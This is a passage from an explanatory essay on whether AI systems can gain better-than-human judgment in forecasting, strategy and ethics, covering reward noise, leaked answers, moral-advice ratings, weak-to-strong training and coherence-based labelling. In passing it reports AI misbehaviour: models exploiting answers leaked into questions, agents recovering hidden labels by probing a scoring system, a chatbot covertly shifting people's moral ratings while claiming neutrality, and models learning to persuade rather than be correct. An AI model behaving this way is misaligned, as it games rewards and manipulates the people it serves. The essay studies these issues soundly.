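These comparisons can't fully separate the two explanations, because OpenAI and its competitors don't publish everything they train on. They may already train on resolved questions, in which case some of what looks like general ability comes from forecasting practice. The obvious test is to measure one of the strongest models before and after training on forecasts, but nobody has published such a test.

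### Noisy outcomes, leaked answers and rare events

Luck has a large effect on forecasting scores. If each event in a set of similar questions has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% needs about 340 questions before they can expect to lead one who says 60% by two standard errors. A model trained on forecasting scores has to learn from differences like this.

Levy tested how much the luck matters by turning school mathematics problems into forecasts. If the answer to a problem was 60, Levy treated it as a 60% chance, flipped a weighted coin and gave the training program only the result, 100 or 0. The model could still earn the best average reward by answering 60. In one run it learned nearly as well as a model trained with the exact answers, but in another, with different coin flips, it did barely better than a model trained without useful feedback. The model was small, and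 larger training sets would average out more of the luck.

For real events, Levy rewarded a model for matching the market price instead of the outcome, because the price is much less noisy. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to match the price more closely than Claude Sonnet 3.5 did. But this method gives up the main advantage of outcomes, since a market price summarizes people's judgment and the model learns any persistent bias in it.

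Leaked answers are a more practical problem. A search engine can return an old article that someone has since updated, or rank pages by what later turned out to matter. The questions can also leak answers. Chandak and colleagues found that over 40% of the questions they had selected contained the answer. Training on the unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

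Strict filters can also keep useful evidence from a model. In a transcript from a variant of Afifi and colleagues' test, their model estimated, as of June 11, 2026, how likely Donald Trump was to have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filter rejected two pages that the model tried to open, and the model relied mostly on evidence about 2018 and 2024. A lack of recent news may help explain why all the models in that study did so badly against the market.

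*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids leaks by training a model on events that haven't happened yet. Every evening, the model forecasts things that should be settled the next day, such as the highest temperature in Dallas. The system stores the model's searches, reasoning and forecasts, fills in the rewards a day later and then updates the model. The drawback is that the model only practises forecasting one day ahead.

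Rare events are hard for a different reason. If an event has a 1% chance, saying 3% adds only 0.0004 to the average Brier score, while saying 60% for an event with a 70% chance adds 0.01. Training on the Brier score therefore penalises the second mistake 25 times as much, even though tripling the estimated risk of a war could change what a government does. The log score is better here because it penalises the second mistake only a little over twice as much as the first. But no scoring rule can make up for a lack of examples. Among 400 comparable events with a 1% chance, about four will happen, and there may not be 400 comparable situations for a war between major powers. Afifi and colleagues excluded questions with market prices below 10%, so their model had little training on unlikely events.

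### Questions that resolve too late to train on

The forecasts people most want are often about the next ten or twenty years, but the questions in the training studies resolved within days, weeks or a few months. A developer who asks a model today what a trade policy will have done by 2036 can't reward the answer until then, when the model will be long out of date.

Using old questions doesn't solve this. To practise on ten-year forecasts that resolved in 2026, a model must know nothing about events after 2016. A developer could pretrain a model only on text from before then, but it would miss a decade of writing, including most of what people have written about modern AI. Many of the outcomes would also share causes, so they would teach the model less than the same number of independent outcomes. For example, thousands of forecasts made in 2016 about trade, travel, employment and public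 debt would all have depended on whether there was a pandemic in 2020. A model trained on them might learn a lot about that decade but little that applies to others.

One substitute is to check whether a model's long-range forecasts agree with each other. For example, the chance that a party wins the next election and the chance that it doesn't should add up to 100%. Chandak and colleagues tested their model on questions reaching as far as 2028, and training reduced its inconsistencies by 44% on one measure and 19% on another. Good forecasts must be consistent, but a model that gives the party a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of not winning is as consistent as one that gives the reverse.

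The remaining hope is that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting. Some of it probably does, since a good forecaster at any range looks up how often similar things have happened and avoids overconfidence. Ye and colleagues' results are mildly encouraging. Training on several dates per event helped most with the forecasts made furthest ahead. It improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome, and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days. But two weeks before an event, much of the relevant news is already out. A twenty-year forecast depends more on which causes will matter in the end. A developer could keep retraining a judge on settled short-range questions, but would have no settled long-range questions for checking whether the judge had picked the right causes.

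## Strategy and ethics: outcomes without a comparison, standards in dispute

Strategy lacks an automatic verifier mainly because nobody sees how the rejected plans would have turned out. Games and experiments avoid this problem by letting several players start from the same position, so their plans can be compared. In ethics, the main obstacle is that people disagree about the standard for judging an answer.

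### Strategy with a score

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players make private deals and then all move at once, so anyone can break a promise. Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an online league in 2022, scoring more than twice the human average and ranking in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. The rules of Diplomacy provide a reliable score, but that wasn't enough by itself, because part of the skill is knowing how people react to an offer or a betrayal. Meta's researchers had earlier found that a program trained only by playing against itself adopted strategies that didn't fit with those of programs trained on human games, so Cicero learned from human games too.

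Choosing which experiments to run is also a kind of strategy, and it depends less on other people. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested it with eight AI research tasks, such as selecting pretraining data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same one for every model, wrote the programs and ran them on a single chip for up to 40 hours per attempt. Twenty-four human experts also used this agent under the same limits, and they could not use AI to design or interpret experiments.

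Their main measure, the compute multiplier, is the computing time an expert's attempt needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model's attempt needed to reach it. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), which is like matching an expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. Its attempts cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for the experts'. The model was compared with the best expert attempt on each task, but 24 experts over eight tasks is only about three per task, so a larger group would probably have set a higher standard.

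The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results relative to the experts', ignoring computing time, has doubled only about every 14.6 months. So the models' speed at matching experts has grown much faster than the relative quality of their final results. When Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final submissions, it found no component new to the research literature, though the experts' submissions had none either. The best experts were also better at telling a real improvement from luck. They measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored gains smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

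All eight tasks had a score that a program could calculate quickly and accurately. Jaffe and Sherburn also ran four of them with the score hidden from the models. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant, and the comparison was unfair to the models because the experts had seen their scores. Both models built their own tests to replace the missing score, but Opus 4.5's often predicted it poorly. The experiment removed a checker that the models could use while they worked, so it doesn't show how well they would do if they had never trained with one.

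Jaffe and Sherburn note that the laboratories may not be training models directly to choose experiments, so the improvement could be a by-product of general progress. If so, that progress has carried over to a skill that matters in strategy, but only to a version of it with fast and reliable feedback.

Software also lets us try both options and compare the results, which most decisions don't allow. Suppose a coding agent can choose a quick fix or a cleaner design. Both pass today's tests, and the cleaner design is better only if it makes later changes easier. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) looks for decisions like this in records of agents' work, continues the work to the end from each option, and compares the results. A model's score is how often it picks the option that did better, using only what was known at the time. A developer could use this comparison as a reward, but each comparison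 would take a lot of compute because both options have to run to the end.

### Businesses, real and simulated

Real business results can be used to score predictions about which of two ventures will do better. *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026) describes a contest in which AI models and people predicted the success of new ventures. According to New York University's Stern School of Business, the best model picked the more successful of two ventures nearly four times out of five, compared with about three times out of five for the best person. Averaging many predictions, or combining people with AI, did no better than the best model alone.

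A difference like this matters more when someone has many ventures to choose from. Suppose an investor runs a knockout among 16 ventures, comparing two at a time. If the investor picks the better one 80% of the time, the best venture has about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of winning all four rounds. At 60% accuracy the chance is 13%, and with coin tosses it is 6%.

The tournament is good evidence of better-than-human skill at forecasting what will succeed, which is one part of strategy. But the founders had already chosen their plans, so the models didn't have to come up with one or predict how a venture would have done with a different product or price.

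Simulated companies test planning as well. The Lowdown Blog's *Can Gen AI Really Outperform Human CEOs?* (2024) describes an experiment in which 344 students and bank executives competed with GPT-4o, a now-old OpenAI model, at running a simulated company. GPT-4o did better on most measures, but it handled sudden shocks badly, so the simulated board fired it sooner than it fired the best students. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) tested 34 language models on Back Bay Battery, a business-school exercise about balancing current profit against investment in a new technology. Results in the exercise are delayed, and players can't undo some decisions. But researchers can restart it, so every model faces the same situation.

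Skill in a simulator will help in a real company only if the simulator is right about the things that matter. Its designers had to decide how fast the new technology would improve and how customers would respond, and a model trained in the simulator learns those assumptions as if they were facts. If the simulated customers never resent a price rise, the model may learn to raise prices every quarter. General habits, such as keeping some cash in reserve, might carry over better because they help in many markets. A developer could check whether skills carry over by training a model in one simulator and testing it in others written by different people, but this would miss any mistake that all the simulators share.

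### Decisions made once

*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) argues that computers overtook people at trading because trading relies on numbers, while strategists work with news, reports and memos that computers long struggled to handle. Language models have mostly removed that obstacle, but a company may still make only a few major strategic decisions in a decade, while a trading program can get the results of thousands of trades in a day. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point about using a strategy's profits as a reward. The measure is clear enough, but results are slow and few.

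Comparing many companies is of limited help. Suppose a good strategy has the large effect of raising a company's chance of success from 50% to 60%. Researchers would have to randomly assign about 200 similar companies to that strategy and another 200 to the ordinary one to expect a difference of two standard errors. Even then, they would know only that the strategy works on average, while a board considering a takeover bid wants to know whether it would work for its own company.

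Without such results, a model has to rely on what it has read and what people liked. Fashionable advice does well on both counts because many people have written it down and most readers find it reasonable. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) coined the word "trendslop" for this kind of LLM advice in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*. Their complaint fits the verifier-limit view but doesn't prove it, since consultants also give fashionable advice.

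Carlsmith suggests that researchers could simulate societies with and without a policy and compare the results. This would give policy debates something like a right answer. The most natural use of these simulations is to test methods of judging policies, for example by checking whether people who hear AI systems argue about a policy become better at predicting its effects. A method that fails in a simple simulated society probably wouldn't work in a real one, though success in the simulation would be weaker evidence that it would work.

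### What would better moral judgment be?

Without an agreed standard, "better" moral judgment could mean closer agreement with experts, greater coherence, more care with facts, or closer agreement with what people would accept on reflection. A developer could try to turn any of these into a reward.

Agreement with experts is the easiest standard to use. A developer could collect moral philosophers' answers to hard cases and reward a model for matching them. But if the model became wiser than the philosophers, it would disagree with them and lose reward. A model trained this way on the respectable opinion of 1700 would have lost reward for condemning slavery. Experts also disagree with one another. In TASTE, a benchmark from Anthropic that asks which of two AI safety research proposals is better, researchers agree with the official answers an estimated 77% of the time. If a model agrees less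 often than that, the score alone can't show whether its judgment is worse or better than the researchers'.

A program can check some aspects of the coherence of a model's moral judgments without relying on anyone's moral opinions. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral questions could change when the options were labeled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". A developer could ask each question in several forms and reward a model for giving the same answer every time. This would remove a real fault, but a model that calls every action permissible is also consistent, so coherence would need to be combined with some other standard.

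Deciding when two cases are alike is also hard. Nobody thinks the labels should matter, but it may matter whether you made a promise to a child or to a company. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes the hope that an AI adviser would be more consistent and impartial than a person. Critics reply that moral values depend on context and change over time. A reward for treating like cases alike would therefore build in somebody's view of which differences matter.

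Training a model to be careful with facts looks more promising. Suppose a woman asks whether to tell her brother that their late father had another child. Good advice depends partly on inheritance law, on whether a DNA test is likely to reveal the secret anyway, and on how people usually react to such news. A grader can check what the model says about the law, and studies of other families can help with the rest. A model could give better advice than any human adviser just by knowing much more about these things. But a model rewarded only for getting facts right might learn to give accurate background and avoid the question. The facts also don't settle whether the brother has a right to know.

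The most ambitious standard is what people would accept on reflection. Philosophers often aim for reflective equilibrium, which someone reaches by revising general principles or judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith wants AI systems to reason in ways that people would endorse after this kind of reflection. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote this in a personal capacity, doesn't assume that ethics has objectively correct answers. For example, there may be several ways to extend our present moral views to the use of pigs in medical experiments, none of them uniquely right.

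This standard would allow a model to be better than any living person, because people's considered views might differ a lot from their present ones. But nobody can observe what people would think after ideal reflection. A developer could instead give people time, information and the best objections, then ask for their verdict. The model would probably supply some of the information, and could learn to steer the verdict. Carlsmith describes an AI system that can tell that people's answer to a question will depend on how it presents the question, so the system can't settle the question just by asking them.

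Waiting to see whether people keep their new opinion doesn't solve this problem. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people rated how immoral an event was from 1 to 9 and then discussed it with a chatbot. The researchers had told the chatbot to present itself as neutral while pushing low ratings up and high ratings down. The changes lasted even though the chatbot chose its side based on the person's first rating rather than the merits of the case.

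### What ratings of moral advice measure

Most attempts to show that AI gives good moral advice have asked ordinary people to rate it. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 US adults rated explanations of why certain acts were wrong or acceptable, without being told who had written them. They preferred GPT-4's explanations to the human ones on almost every measure. However, the human explanations were not a strong comparison, because they came from university students.

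Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, chose a more demanding comparison, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated Appiah's and GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas from the column. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, and about equally nuanced.

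This shows that people like AI advice at least as much as an expert's, but not that the advice is better. The word "perceived" in the paper's title reflects this limit. The raters had no outcome to check the advice against and didn't have to live with the consequences. They could judge only how the advice read, so a clear and sympathetic answer would do well whether or not it was wise.

Some researchers have tried to separate style from substance. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, argues that GPT-4's advantage in their study came from its wording. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* compares GPT-4 with Appiah on 20 dilemmas, using raters who have experience with ethical decisions. The study gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model so that their styles would be similar. This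 is a fairer comparison, but the raters still judged how useful the advice seemed.

On questions with known answers, researchers can measure persuasion and truth separately. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI and human advisers argued for answers, some of them false. People judged the AI advisers more persuasive, likeable and reliable than the human ones, but the human advisers most clearly did better when arguing for the truth. They did worst when they had to defend an answer they believed was false, perhaps because their discomfort showed.

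These results matter for training because ratings like these are an obvious substitute reward for moral advice. Persuasiveness would act like the noise in the earlier bell-curve example. If its standard deviation were twice that of quality, an answer rated 5 points above average would be only 1 point better in quality, on average. A model trained on the ratings would mostly learn to persuade, and the developer might have no other measure to reveal this.

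### Can anyone check philosophy?

A developer could ask philosophers to judge the reasoning behind advice instead of how it sounds. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, doubts this would be enough. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai points out that a proof can settle a mathematical argument, whereas someone may always have another reply to a philosophical one. Dai compares philosophy to a computer that can keep revising its answer. It may eventually stop at the right one, but nobody watching can tell whether the current answer is final, so a developer can't know which of today's answers to reward.

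Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and learning from this to do both differently in future. A model might learn to imitate the evaluation, and a developer could then search for arguments that score well. But there are few examples of people proposing really new ideas, and nobody can observe the changes in how a philosopher thinks. Dai worries that a system with only the evaluation part could go badly wrong in the long run, and that people wouldn't notice because they have no good account of what makes philosophy succeed.

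Carlsmith agrees that evaluation is the main difficulty but is more hopeful about it. By "conceptual research", Carlsmith means work that people have to judge without being able to test it by experiment or formal methods. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions. People have a poor record of judging conceptual research, as long disagreements in philosophy and politics show. But analytic philosophers agree reasonably well on what counts as a good argument or a serious objection, even when they disagree about the conclusion. A developer could use these shared standards to reward good reasoning without rewarding particular answers.

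Ethics is still the hardest case for Carlsmith because it never provides the kind of feedback that forecasting does. Researchers can see how moral opinion has changed, but not whether it has improved. Carlsmith still expects sufficiently advanced AI systems to be capable of good philosophy, and worries more about getting them to use that ability. In a comment on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Dai replies that human judgments don't seem safe to train against when the model is much more capable than the judges. Dai adds that philosophers disagree so much that many of their ways of reasoning must be wrong, so it matters a great deal whose judgments a developer uses.

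Criticism can partly replace a verifier. For example, most philosophers gave up the once common definition of knowledge as justified true belief because of counterexamples. If you look at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time, your belief about the time is true and justified, yet most people would say you don't know the time. A developer could have one model propose principles and another look for cases that refute them. A proof checker could also confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, though not that the premises are true.

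These checks can rule out bad arguments and still leave more than one position. If a principle implies that you should sacrifice one innocent person to save five, some people will reject the principle and others will accept the implication. Both positions can be consistent, and their defenders have long known the objections.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog argues that partial checks could still let AI make substantial progress in philosophy. Most philosophers can recognise better philosophy than they can write, so they could train a model that is somewhat better than they are. That model could judge the next one, and so on. The essay estimates about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. It also admits that the process might produce an ideal Kantian and an equally skilled ideal utilitarian. Errors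 could build up too. If each new model had a 5% chance of picking up a mistake that its judge couldn't see, a series of 20 models would have only a 36% chance of avoiding all such mistakes.

Another plan in the essay comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. A developer would build several AI systems that reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. The developer would test which does best in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask that one about ethics. This plan uses verifiers to choose a method of reasoning, and relies on that method also working in ethics.

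Whether it would carry over depends on how different philosophy is from other subjects. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* describes the Oxford philosopher's view that philosophy differs from the sciences no more than they differ from one another. If so, AI that can do science should be able to do philosophy. The post considers Dai more likely to be right. A commenter asks why, if Williamson is correct, people have formalized much of mathematics and some of science but nothing comparable in philosophy.

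Carlsmith proposes an experiment to test how much AI criticism helps. Researchers would plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who can't spot them, and see whether those people do better with help from AI critics. The researchers could score the results because they would know where the mistakes were. They could do this for a false step or an ambiguous word, but not for a moral premise that they were wrong about themselves.

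## Can better-than-human judgment be drawn out of pretraining?

The verifier-limit view implies that better-than-human judgment in strategy or ethics has to come mainly from pretraining. If so, a developer would have to draw it out of the model without being able to check the answers. Experiments show that pretraining can produce better judgment than any single author in the training data had, on at least some kinds of question. Drawing out that judgment, and knowing that you have succeeded, is much harder on questions nobody can check.

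### How a model could exceed the people it learned from

A model can average out the mistakes of the people whose data it learns from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models only to predict the next character in written records of online chess games, without showing them the board or telling them the rules. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, yet it played at about 1500. By the standard rating formula, a 1500 player scores about 95% against a 1000 player.

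The result depends on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable output. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the other 60% are split evenly among six other moves. A model that copies these frequencies also finds the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it almost always plays the most common move, which here is the best one. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, a model that exactly reproduces the mix of moves in its training data can't outperform the best of the players it learned from.

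Averaging corrects people's mistakes only if those mistakes vary. If 60% of chess players fall for the same trap, a low-temperature model makes the same mistake every time. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 didn't exceed that rating, which Zhang and colleagues link to less diversity in its data. Shared mistakes are a concern for strategy and ethics because people who live at the same time tend to share assumptions.

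A model can also pool what different people know. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest, a model trained on their writing got over 80% of the facts right. In another experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, in a few specialist areas. With enough experts, the model got nearly everything right, as long as the experts wrote mostly about what they knew.

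That condition is plausible for cryptography, because people who know nothing about it rarely write about it. It is much less plausible for politics, business and morality, because nearly everyone has opinions about them.

Some questions need facts from several experts. If one expert knows which company Ana works for and another knows which city the company is in, a model could combine the two facts to work out which city Ana works in. Abreu and colleagues' model answered 34% of such questions correctly when it had to answer immediately, versus 20% for a simple guessing rule. It answered over 60% correctly when it could write out the connecting fact. Pretraining can therefore leave a model with two facts that it connects only when it can write out its reasoning. The experiment didn't test skills that none of the experts had.

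Finally, a model can infer something that no document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a model learned the distances between an unnamed place, "City 50337", and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. It could then identify the place as Paris and name a food people eat there, without writing out any reasoning. Other models, trained only on the results of individual coin flips, could report whether the coin was biased. The models were unreliable when the hidden pattern was complex. A person with a map could also have found Paris, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can find patterns people have missed.

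### Predicting the results of experiments

Scientific papers allow a more direct comparison with experts. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested neuroscientists and language models on 200 abstracts from a neuroscience journal, each paired with a version altered to give a different result. Neuroscientists picked the real version 63.4% of the time, and those with the most expertise on each item picked it 66.2% of the time. The 15 language models averaged 81.4%.

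The researchers measured which version of an abstract each model assigned a higher probability, instead of asking for its opinion. This avoids the problem in the earlier Alzheimer's example, where a base model writes what people would write even if it is capable of better judgment. Both versions of an abstract state their result with the same confidence, so the model only has to assign a higher probability to the true one. Base models did slightly better than the same models after training for conversation.

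The models don't seem to have been imitating the experts. The items that were hard for people were mostly not the ones that were hard for the models (a correlation of 0.15), whereas different models mostly had trouble with the same items (0.75). The researchers found no sign that the models had memorized the abstracts. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that reported the result, so they were using the background and methods too. However, whoever wrote each abstract already knew the result and may have hinted at it in the opening. The experts would have seen any such hints too, but a language model may be better at detecting them.

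This is probably the best evidence that pretraining alone can produce better-than-expert judgment, but the judgment is narrow. Choosing between two possible results is easier than proposing an experiment, and neuroscience papers follow many regularities that a reader could learn from thousands of them.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether language models could predict which of two AI research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. GPT-4.1 got about 52% right even when it could consult earlier papers. After training on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons, it got 77% right on 1,585 newer ones. On 45 harder comparisons, the trained system got 29 right (64.4%) and a majority vote of five experts got 22 right (48.9%). With so few comparisons, luck could explain part of the difference.

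The training used real outcomes, so it doesn't show that this skill could have been drawn out without them. But the same training raised the older GPT-3.5 only from 45% to 53.7%. If training on the 6,000 outcomes were enough to produce the skill, GPT-3.5 should have gained more. Much of the skill therefore probably came from GPT-4.1's greater general ability and more recent knowledge.

Results in other sciences are less encouraging. *SciPredict* (2026) tested models on experiments published after the models' training data ended. The models couldn't predict the results reliably, and their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, while human experts' confidence was a good one. Poor calibration can make even good judgment hard to use, because a developer who wants to act only on a model's best judgments needs to know which ones those are.

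### Training a strong model on a weaker one's labels

If a model already knows more than its supervisors, they only have to make clear which task they mean, not teach it the task. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), using a small model in place of human supervisors. They trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, and it made many mistakes. They trained a much larger model on those labels and, for comparison, separately trained the larger model on correct labels.

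They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (result − weak supervisor's score) / (ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

The ceiling is the larger model's score after training on correct labels. If the weak supervisor scores 60, the larger model trained on its labels scores 72, and the ceiling is 80, the larger model recovers 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, a share of 0.6. A model that copied its supervisor, mistakes included, would recover a share of 0.

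The larger models almost always did better than their supervisors, but how much better depended on the task:

| Task | Share of the gap recovered by plain training |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, including some on ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with a very weak supervisor, and often over 50% for the largest models |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, and over 40% with some that were closer in size |
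| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

Predicting preferences is the closest of these to judging a business plan or a piece of moral advice, and it gave the worst results.

The researchers improved the results on the language questions by also rewarding the larger model for sticking to its own confident predictions when the labels disagreed. With the weakest supervisor and the largest model, this raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. This reward didn't help on every set of questions, and it would also reinforce the model's confident mistakes.

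*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) discusses why a model might correct its supervisor's mistakes. Pretraining has given the model concepts such as truth, and the simplest rule that roughly fits the labels may be the one the supervisor intended. For example, if a supervisor mislabels 20% of answers at random, "approve correct answers" is still the simplest rule that fits most of the labels. But if the supervisor also approves every answer with a confident tone, "approve answers that are correct or sound confident" fits perfectly, and the model may learn that rule instead. People's mistakes about strategy and ethics are more likely to follow patterns like this than to be random.

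Developers can also try to find and remove the bad labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) predicts from the weak model's internal activity whether each of its labels is right, and trains the stronger model only on the labels that look trustworthy. In several domains, this worked nearly as well as training on correct labels.

The largest improvement came from AI agents. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods to predict people's preferences between chatbot answers, and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and code, while another that the researchers tried worked on mathematics but not on code. When the researchers adapted one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training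 data, it gained only half a point, which could have been noise.

The agents could submit predictions an unlimited number of times, and each time they received a score based on hidden correct answers. They worked out some of those answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing how the score changed. So although the methods don't train on correct labels, the agents needed correct labels to find the methods. Nobody can run the same search on moral questions, so using these methods in ethics would depend on the same hope as Shulman's plan.

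### Searching for answers that fit together

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), developed by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, works without a supervisor. It looks for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. Suppose a model has to judge two claims, that honesty is less harmful than lying and that writing correct code is less harmful than cheating on its tests. Both claims follow from a single idea of harm, so the model can predict each label from the other better when both are marked true than when one is marked true and the other false.

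ICM gives each set of labels a score:

U = αP − I

P is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives each label when it sees all the others. I is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked as correct. The weight α, which usually starts at 50, sets how much predictability counts. If a model gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9 and there are no contradictions, U is 50 × 4 × ln 0.9, or about −21. With probabilities of 0.6, U is about −102. Without the count of contradictions, marking every claim as true would score well, because the labels would be very predictable.

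There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM searches step by step. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most probable given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions this causes. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, which helps it escape a poor starting point. It does this less often as the search goes on, keeping a change that lowers U by 2 about 82% of the time at the start and about 17% after 2,500 steps. The developer then trains the model on the labels or shows them to it as examples.

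| Question | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with ICM's labels | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem right? | 78.1% | 77.0% | – |
| Is this answer to a question that invites a common misconception true? | 92.0% | 90.9% | – |
| Which of two answers is more helpful and harmless? | – | 68.0% | 65.5% with labels from people |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | 60% for people judging the posts |

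The blog task is the clearest case of a model doing better than people. The researchers knew the bloggers' genders because the bloggers had stated them, but five annotators could hardly identify them. However, the annotators weren't experts, and the model needed little help to beat them. In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues got about 75% accuracy from the same base model by asking it without giving any examples.

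ICM's result on helpfulness is an effect of averaging, as in the chess experiment. The researchers defined the right answer as the majority vote of four people, but each human label they used for comparison came from one person. ICM therefore predicted a group's opinion better than one member's labels did, which can't show that the model's judgment is better than the group's.

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model for a version of Claude Sonnet 4. The resulting assistant did about as well overall as one trained on Anthropic's human labels. It was better at conversation and safety but worse at mathematics and code. This makes ICM a practical way to save on labelling. However, another Anthropic reward model scored the assistants, so the comparison has the usual weakness of AI judges.

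Much simpler methods work almost as well. Shrivastava and colleagues found that showing a base model a few examples with random labels recovered 53% to 93% of the improvement from many correctly labelled examples. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so they must mostly help the model recognise what kind of question it is answering. Using the model's own predictions as examples, with contradictions removed, recovered 83% to 100%.

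These figures come from small training sets. With about 30,000 examples instead of about 2,000, correct labels raised accuracy by about ten more points, while the simple methods improved less or not at all. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that larger sets of correct labels teach the model something new. They didn't test ICM on the larger sets, but it would probably face the same limit if it only draws out what the model already has.

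The test on misconceptions also leaked some of the answers, because ICM's rule against contradictions used the correct labels to decide which answers belonged together. If a model correctly labeled London as a wrong answer to a question, the rule could lead it to label Rome and Moscow wrong too.

### When human opinion is easier to find than the truth

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains why ICM often finds the truth even though its score doesn't measure truth. The paper shows that several methods of this kind, including debate, look for the set of answers to which the pretrained model gives the highest joint probability. This is also the set that takes the least information to describe if you already have the model. The supervision therefore comes from pretraining, and the methods should work when the model's probabilities closely match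 the process that produces the right answers, and fail when they don't.

For example, a model trained only on medical writing from 1830 might label claims about the causes of cholera. Many doctors of the time blamed foul air, and labels based on that theory would be consistent and easy to predict from one another, so ICM could choose them with high confidence. Labels based on the theory that cholera spreads through water would also be consistent, but they would score lower because few of the texts support it.

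Wen and colleagues tested ICM on a concept that wasn't salient to the model, meaning the model had no reason to think of it. They pretended that someone liked only poems that mention the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance, because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun.

In that test, the model had no way of knowing what the researchers wanted. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, show that similar failures happen when the instructions are clear. In one experiment, they gave models political statements and asked which were factually correct. Nearly every method sorted the statements more by whether they leaned left or right than by whether they were true. In another, they added a note to mathematics problems saying that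 a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to a solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense usually lowered it by less than two.

Canavan and colleagues also tested easy-to-hard generalization, which means training a model on easy questions with reliable answers in the hope that what it learns also works on hard ones. They trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to detect whether statements about which of two numbers is larger were true, then used it to pick out malicious computer commands. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. On the political statements, its output also tracked political leaning more than truth. A commenter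 on Shrivastava and colleagues' post adds that training on easy examples works poorly if the hard ones are different enough.

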